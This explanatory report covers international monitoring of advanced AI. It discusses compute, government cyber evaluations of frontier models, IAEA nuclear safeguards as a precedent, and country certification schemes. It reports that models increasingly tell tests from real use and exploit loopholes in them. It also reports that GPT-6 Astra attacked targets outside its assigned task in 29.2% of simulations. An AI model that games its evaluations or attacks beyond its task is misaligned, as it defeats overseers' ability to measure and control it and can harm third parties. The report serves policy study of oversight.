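# International Monitoring of AI Capabilities: Institutions, Public-Private Cooperation and Deterrence

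## Why governments want to monitor AI capabilities, and the forms an institution can take

International monitoring of AI capabilities is the effort by governments, and by bodies they set up jointly, to learn what the most advanced AI systems can do and whether the companies that build them follow any rules. It includes tests of a model's hacking ability, audits of a company's internal controls, counts of the chips in a data centre and, in the most far-reaching proposals, inspectors with treaty rights. Some of these arrangements already operate, while others exist only as drafts.

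Governments want to monitor AI capabilities partly because developers know far more about them than governments do. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The United States accounted for 59 notable models that year and China for 35. The most capable models are also the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, data volume or training time of several of their largest systems. Fudan University notes in a commentary on the AI Index that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

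Outsiders have little evidence with which to check a company's account of its model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers have and the other side in a dispute lacks, including the model itself, the training data, records of design decisions, usage logs, and enough computing power to run a serious analysis. A court can order a company to hand over some of this, but a foreign government usually cannot, and the two countries that build most of the leading models are rivals.

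*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The report also found that testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and exploit loopholes in the test.

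No government can deal with all these risks at home. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper with several contributors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the standard argument that AI products and the damage from cyberattacks or accidents cross borders, so a country with strict rules is still exposed to risks from countries with looser ones. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, starts from the same premise. It proposes a framework with the United Nations at the centre, whereas Ho and colleagues allow that a smaller group of leading or like-minded states may need to act first on urgent risks.

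### Frontier models, compute and capability tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fitted this definition. The Chinese company Moonshot AI named these two as still ahead of its own new model, Kimi K3. Which models qualify changes with every big release, so the definition is awkward to write into a law. *Data on AI Models*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, instead defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out.

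Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Total compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI ran around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, which means each chip averaged roughly a hundred trillion operations per second. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4.

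Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because it is a number and because models with more of it tend to score better on tests. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to pick out models that may pose "systemic risks". However, outsiders often have to guess the figure. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a count from about mid-2025, it found 33 models above the EU threshold and another 22 that it believed were below it but could not rule out. Compute is also only a proxy for ability. Bengio and colleagues note that gains increasingly come from work after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power on each answer, so two models trained with the same compute can differ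 considerably in ability.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute used by five AI developers, from the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at OpenAI down to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. These estimates add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world, so monitoring only the best-known developers would miss most of the world's AI compute.

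A capability evaluation is a structured, direct test of what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced AI, ran one on Kimi K3 and published it as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Part of the evaluation used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where a full break-in takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, badly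 defended networks by itself once someone directs it to them and gives it a way in.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its 2.8 trillion trained parameters and, with enough hardware, run or alter it without Moonshot's servers. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 465* that such models undercut the assumption behind most AI policy, that a few companies control access and a government can intervene through them. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed.) How long closed models stay ahead therefore matters. In AISI figures that Clark reports, two leading open models performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. That gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It was wider on long, chained attacks. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, using a different measure, put the gap at 6 to 7 months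 in October 2026. On either estimate, a government that discovers a dangerous skill in a closed model may have only about half a year before something similar is free to download.

### What an international body could do

In 2023, when governments had barely begun to test models themselves, two papers classified the existing ideas for international AI institutions. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions, from safety research to control over inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a governance organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a collaborative that spreads access to AI, and a joint safety research project. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. Together, the two papers cover the following jobs, each with a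 commonly cited precedent.

| Function | What the body does | Usual precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Experts review the evidence and write a common account of it | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Standard setting | Members agree on rules and help national regulators apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering |
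| Inspection | Inspectors check whether practice matches what a state has declared or promised | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Enforcement | Members restrict dangerous technology or penalise those who break the rules | Nuclear Suppliers Group and other export-control groups |
| Emergency response | Officials warn of an incident and coordinate the reply | Financial Stability Board |
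| Joint research | States pool money, equipment and scientists | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
| Sharing of benefits | The body supplies technology to countries that lack it, sometimes on conditions | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

The IPCC is the most favorable of these comparisons, but it is still a strained one. Ho and colleagues point out that its latest assessment at the time had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, and that research on the risks of advanced AI offered nothing comparable. Maas and Villalobos relay two further objections: almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and climate scientists have rich data, while people who study digital technology often face restrictions on theirs.

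The difficulty with inspection is getting states to consent to it. Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring that begins with self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. FATF and ICAO go further and check whether a country's own regulators follow good practice. At the intrusive end, inspectors would visit large data centres, partly as the IAEA visits nuclear sites. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree. Aviation suggests a way to help enforce checks on regulators, since states can close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification. Maas and Villalobos summarise a proposal by Robert Trager and others to copy this for AI. An international body would certify countries, and members would put up trade barriers against uncertified ones. Each government would police its own companies, so fewer industrial secrets would have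 to leave the country.

Calls for "an IAEA for AI" can mean several of these things at once. Maas and Villalobos's review describes the agency as a regulator, an inspectorate and, through the fuel bank, a supplier of risky technology on conditions. "CERN for AI" is also vague. Some people who use the phrase want an open laboratory, while other plans for joint research would give one international project a monopoly on the most dangerous work. Ho and colleagues considered a project limited to safety research, but worried that companies would refuse access to their models and that the project would draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful. Sharing benefits could draw reluctant states into a regime, but a body that distributes powerful general-purpose models may also spread the dangerous uses it was meant to contain.

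Ho and colleagues' scheme has no separate institution for emergency response. Maas and Villalobos include one, though they found few proposals for it and suspected that an international body might react too slowly to a dangerous system already in use.

Both lists have lasted. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still works from the seven models, with slow diplomacy and capture by industry as its main worries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the four institutions and cites a comparison with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in which no single model fitted AI. Since 2023, though, much of the argument has moved to membership. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen bodies and instruments, among them the organisation in their title, which China proposed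 in July 2025 and which would admit any sovereign state. They computed an orientation score for each:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is scored from 0 to 1 according to how much the founding text emphasizes it. The Western-led bodies, several of which admit only states that share their values, had negative scores, while WAICO scored +2. The formula adds three terms and subtracts two, so scores can range from −2 to +3, and this imbalance partly explains the clear split between the camps. The count of working institutional features is more reliable. It gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act scored five, and WAICO, which in June 2026 had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, scored one.

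### Assurance, legal obligation and deterrence

Every monitoring body needs some leverage over the developer or state it watches. The mildest form is assurance, in which the monitored party demonstrates its compliance because it benefits from being believed. Examples include company safety frameworks (twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count) and the confidence-building measures that rival militaries use to avoid accidents. Another is the opening stage of a plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. As Clark describes it, American developers would voluntarily give a new standards body their models for review up to 30 days before release. The weakness of a voluntary arrangement is that companies can withdraw from it.

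Legal obligation removes that choice. Hassabis wants testing to become mandatory soon after the tests are shown to work, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were turning practices into law. Obligations are harder to establish between states, because a treaty binds only those that sign it. Ho and colleagues expect some governments to be reluctant to join for fear that others will secretly cheat or that inspectors will take secrets back to their own countries. Negotiators agreed with difficulty on verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention.

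Deterrence requires no agreement. One state prevents another from acting by threatening a response that would make the action not worth taking. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Deterrence depends on information as much as a treaty does, because a threat against a project is ineffective if nobody can tell when the project has begun, and the rival has strong reasons to hide it.

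### Four questions for any arrangement

To assess a monitoring arrangement, readers can ask what its monitors observe, who gets access, who judges the result and what happens after a breach.

What a monitoring institution chooses to observe determines much of what it can learn. Chip counts show the scale of a training run, but they would not have shown how far Kimi K3 gets into a corporate network. The institution's access also limits how closely it can examine a model. Ho and colleagues note that testers can run many evaluations through an API, which lets them query a model without holding a copy, but research into a model's inner workings requires the weights, which companies fear losing.

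Choosing who judges is harder for AI than for uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector of capabilities must be as capable as the party under inspection, unlike an inspector of physical material. Someone with scales and seals can account for nuclear fuel without knowing how to build a bomb. Drawing out a model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation, takes the right prompts, tools and computing budget. A tester who lacks these will underestimate the model and may not notice the error. Possible responses to a breach range from no action, through bad publicity and lost markets, to sabotage.

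The Kimi K3 test shows how uneven the answers can be within one case. The institutes observed the model's behaviour on the simulated network and on 41 tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model was already public, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. The two governments' own specialists, about as qualified as any available, judged the results. They found that K3's protections against misuse did not stop it from attempting attacks. But Moonshot had broken no rule that either institute could enforce, and it later released the weights.

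## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model

Unlike the institutes that tested Kimi K3, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has rules to enforce. Founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, it has legal rights of entry and a procedure for reporting states that break their obligations. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in peaceful use.

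### From declaration to referral

Safeguards begin when a state declares to the agency what nuclear material it holds, where that material is and how each facility is designed. The full procedures apply once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they do not cover ore in a mine. The state must also run a national accounting system, using records that plant operators keep for each "material balance area", a zone in which they measure the material that enters, leaves or stays.

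Inspectors then compare the records with what they find. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact, inspectors can conclude that nobody has opened the container since the last visit, so they do not need to measure its contents again. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists a detached or damaged seal as a possible "anomaly", along with any refusal to let inspectors in. The agency also plans for cheating, such as a state using dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone.

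Two numbers determine how intensively the IAEA inspects. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. A detection goal is the time within which the agency aims to detect that this amount is missing. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

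| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

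The goals in the last column apply where the agency has not yet concluded that a state has no undeclared material. The first row leaves a gap, because a state that already had the metal and a tested workshop could finish the parts in ten days, well before the next monthly check.

If inspectors find a problem that the state cannot explain, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The board can find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw assistance and suspend a member's privileges. The council decides whether to impose sanctions, and the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom can each veto them.

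### A material balance in numbers

At most power reactors the accounting amounts to counting. Fuel comes in discrete assemblies, and the difference between the books and the stock should be zero. Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder, because material sticks in pipes and every measurement has some error. The key figure there is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

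A hypothetical plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It starts the year with 400 kg, receives 900 kg and ships 880 kg, so according to its records 420 kg should remain. The operator measures 416 kg.

MUF = (400 + 900 − 880) − 416 = 4 kg

The 4 kg discrepancy is half a significant quantity, but it may be only measurement error. For this type of plant, the IAEA expects an error of about 0.5% (one standard deviation) when the operator closes the balance. The plant received 900 kg, so the expected error is about 4.5 kg, which is more than the discrepancy.

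Now suppose the state secretly removes 8 kg, a significant quantity. The agency usually sets its statistical tests so that false alarms occur no more than 5% of the time, which here means raising the alarm when the recorded loss reaches about 7.4 kg. Because measurement error can push the recorded loss below that threshold, the test would catch the removal only about 55% of the time. The agency's standard for a "high" probability of detection is 90%.

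The problem grows with the size of the plant. At a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the expected error is 1%. If such a plant handled 5 tonnes of plutonium a year, one standard deviation would be 50 kg, more than six significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also need seals, cameras and more frequent balances to detect diversion that the annual accounts would miss.

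### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

This arithmetic does not help inspectors find material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research site where IAEA inspectors had regularly checked the declared material without reporting a problem. They had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct and had few ways to find out whether it was complete.

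In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2 to close that gap, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and some kinds of waste, and give inspectors access to places outside the declared facilities. Part of the reform needed no new consent from states, because inspectors could already take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work, wherever they had a right of access.

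States had to agree to the protocol separately, though, and many took years to do so or never did. By 2024, 27 years after the reform, the protocol was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, by Nuclear Engineering International's count. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

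Enforcement failed in the case of North Korea. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which members may leave on three months' notice. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council that February, but the council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear device.

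### Inspections in Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's case shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of a well-monitored stockpile. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

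Inspectors regained some access under an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that they had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. The bombed sites stayed closed to them. On 20 November the board demanded that Iran account for its uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and stopped inspections again. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%.

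The main worry is the material closest to weapons grade. The IAEA's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing started. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this stock. At 60% enrichment, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. A year later the agency could give no information about the size, composition or whereabouts of any of Iran's enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* calls it likely that the 60% stock survived the 2025 strikes. The IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran stored some of that stock.

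By November 2026 the agency had gone 17 months without checking material that it should normally verify every month. It had still never seen the new plant at Isfahan and did not know exactly where it was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it will not discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling", Murphy reported from the board meeting on 19 November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

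Iran had been restricting the agency long before the bombing. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, along with a rule that requires a state to submit designs for a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Still, the agency had a close estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% until 13 June 2025, and has had none since. The attacks damaged the enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that other governments relied on to know where the uranium was.

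### Which parts of the system carry over to AI

Many designs for an AI inspectorate borrow from the IAEA, some openly, like Haydn Belfield's proposed International AI Agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. The usual objections are that software is harder to track than uranium, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that governments share no view of the danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

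Chips are the best match for fissile material because they are physical objects and only a few suppliers make the advanced ones. Inspectors could draw up a material balance for them, in which the chips a country has made or imported, minus those it has exported or scrapped, should equal the number in its data centres. In a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controls on hardware, point out that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than fissile material.

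A material balance cannot detect the copying of model weights. It works for uranium because uranium taken from a building is no longer there. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the closing stock matches the opening stock even though a second complete model now exists elsewhere. After Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, no inspector could have recovered the copies.

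AI also lacks a stable equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA's figures for plutonium and uranium are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary because the physics of a bomb did not change. A compute threshold such as the EU's goes out of date because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Any treaty that used a compute threshold would need a procedure for lowering it, and the treaty's members would have to trust whoever ran that procedure.

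Inspectors can also infer purpose more easily from uranium than from chips. The Bushehr power station uses fuel enriched to 4.5%, so an inspector who finds uranium enriched to 60% knows it is far beyond what that station needs. A hall full of AI chips may look much the same whether they are being used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions. Hatz reports a related argument by Alan Hickey, drawn from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that verification will depend on making permitted AI systems easier to distinguish from restricted ones.

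Another common objection, that AI is privately owned, seems less serious. The IAEA already relies on records from plant operators, some of them private companies, and holds the state responsible for them. But governments built the first bombs and reactors themselves, whereas companies built the frontier models and have the expertise. A government that had to declare its country's AI projects might therefore depend on those companies for the contents of the declaration.

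The analogy is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, which does not require them to accept safeguards. Under their "voluntary offer" agreements, the IAEA applies safeguards at facilities selected from those the state has offered. An "IAEA for AI" would have to begin by applying mandatory safeguards in these two countries, which the IAEA has never done.

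In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

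Hatz still finds the comparison useful. It supplies a vocabulary for strategic competition, warns about designs that have already failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. These are reasonable claims, but the selection of works favours them. The review admitted only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI from it, so a writer who thought the comparison worthless had little chance of getting in. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the product of a workshop with specialists on six international institutions, recommends asking which functions AI needs, and worrying less about which institution to copy. (Microsoft builds AI systems and would have to live with the resulting rules.)

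### Certifying countries instead of companies

Certifying countries, as in civil aviation, would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose this in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would set standards for each country to apply to its own developers, then judge whether the country's rules were good enough and enforced.

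The trade barriers in *International Governance of Civilian AI* are bans on importing goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the research centre GovAI, lists as models the aviation body ICAO, its counterpart for shipping, and FATF, which works against money laundering. A stronger version would make the trade restrictions a condition of membership. A country would have to write them into its own law before it could be certified, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries outside.

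In aviation, the pressure to comply comes largely from access to big markets. The United States does not let airlines add routes to it if their home country fails an American assessment against ICAO standards. Officials can enforce this because aircraft have to land at an airport and each airline has a known home country. AI is much harder to stop at a border. An engineer can download an open-weight model from an uncertified country and use it to design a machine part, and a customs officer inspecting the part will find no sign of the model. A ban would be easier to apply to AI services sold across borders, because governments could block the supplier.

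Trade penalties also work best on countries that depend more on the trade than their partners do. American companies own most of the world's AI compute. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would have to give up American AI services or ignore their own rule, and most would probably ignore the rule. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as the military or intelligence. Those may be the systems that rival governments most want to know about.

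### The appeals of autumn 2026

The nuclear comparison came up again at the United Nations in September 2026. In an interview on 16 September, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for secretary-general, called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a fuller Lithuanian account, reports that she wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement and stop competing. On the same day, the outgoing secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for global coordination and warned against a race that erodes safety standards.

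A-Baki did not propose an agency in the interview or say what inspectors would check. She conceded that the Security Council's paralysis is a problem, but did not commit to changing which five countries hold a veto. Under the IAEA's procedure, the council is the last resort, and both leading AI powers could block a case against themselves there.

Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (5 October 2026), he argued that nobody can control how AI spreads, because it has many users, often has both civilian and military uses, and fits into many other systems, while states may keep their most advanced work secret. He thinks calls for a comprehensive ban make political sense, but that verifying one is "practically impossible".

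He is probably right about a comprehensive ban, since no inspectorate could check every computer that might be running a downloaded model. His argument is weaker against an agreement limited to the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips at one site or a few linked sites. His argument also sets a standard that nuclear safeguards have never met. The IAEA plans some of its checks around a detection probability of only 20% and relies on the risk of early exposure to deter states from cheating.

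## Government testing of unreleased models in the United Kingdom and the United States

AISI, a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, test AI models before the public can use them. They can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model, an arrangement called pre-release access. Neither institute has a legal right to inspect models comparable to the right of IAEA inspectors to enter a declared nuclear plant.

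### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, began, as usual, with an agreement between the institute and the developer. Such agreements are voluntary in Britain, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden. An agreement can give AISI more access than an ordinary customer gets. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off classifiers, the filters that developers usually add to block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it does this to measure a model's maximum ability. The results therefore describe a model without some of its safeguards, which is roughly what someone who stole the weights would have.

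The testers then choose which dangerous capabilities to look for. They tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability in two ways. In capture-the-flag tasks, each of which tests a specific skill, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data. In a cyber range, it has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence across several machines on a simulated network. AISI built its ranges because real attacks require these long sequences, which capture-the-flag tasks do not measure.

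In the next step, elicitation, the model runs as an agent, meaning it works through the task by itself over many steps. The testers decide which tools it gets and when to stop it. Until the summer of 2026, AISI's cyber tests normally included open internet access, because a human attacker would have it. AISI also plots a model's progress against the number of tokens (fragments of text) it has used, so readers can judge whether a low score might be due to a low token limit.

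AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete tasks of this level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step range on which AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The comparison with human experts is indirect because it relies on AISI's estimate that a person would need 20 hours.

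AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of the same model, which did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before. The table compares these results with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. The last column gives the true success rates consistent with each result at the 95% confidence level.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks | Plausible success rate |
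|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that range before. AISI also says that its estimate of the frontier can change without a new product release, so a test result applies to one version of a model at one time.

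After testing a model, AISI gives its findings to the developer. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how AISI and the companies use them to strengthen model safeguards. AISI also publishes some results, including those in the factsheet.

The company still decides whether to release a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Two months after that limited release, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available with added safeguards, and it did not need government approval for either decision.

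A developer can also release a model after a worrying result, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Before the release, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that it did so in 29.2% of the simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) puts the rate above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block this kind of activity, were off during the test, so the figure does not measure how often the public version would do the same.

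By December 2026, AISI was having trouble making its tests hard enough for the models. Unlike The Last Ones, its newer range, Zero Energy, has no deliberate way in, and its design went through a security review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Zero Energy also has little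 further use for measuring progress, because a stronger model would get the same score.

### The American agreements and the order of June 2026

The American institute began under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order established it as the AI Safety Institute. It made its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and many expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It kept testing models all the same, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. These allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's AI plan. (In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier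 AI development* (2026) mentioned a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under another new name.)

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that brought the intelligence agencies into the process. He had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The order gave officials until August 1 to set up a classified benchmark for the hacking ability of AI models. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other security officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides which models qualify.

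A developer whose model qualifies may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order protects the company's confidential information and intellectual property during that time. This period comes before the model's release to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together, so the general public may wait longer than a month. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous biological capabilities could fall outside the scheme.

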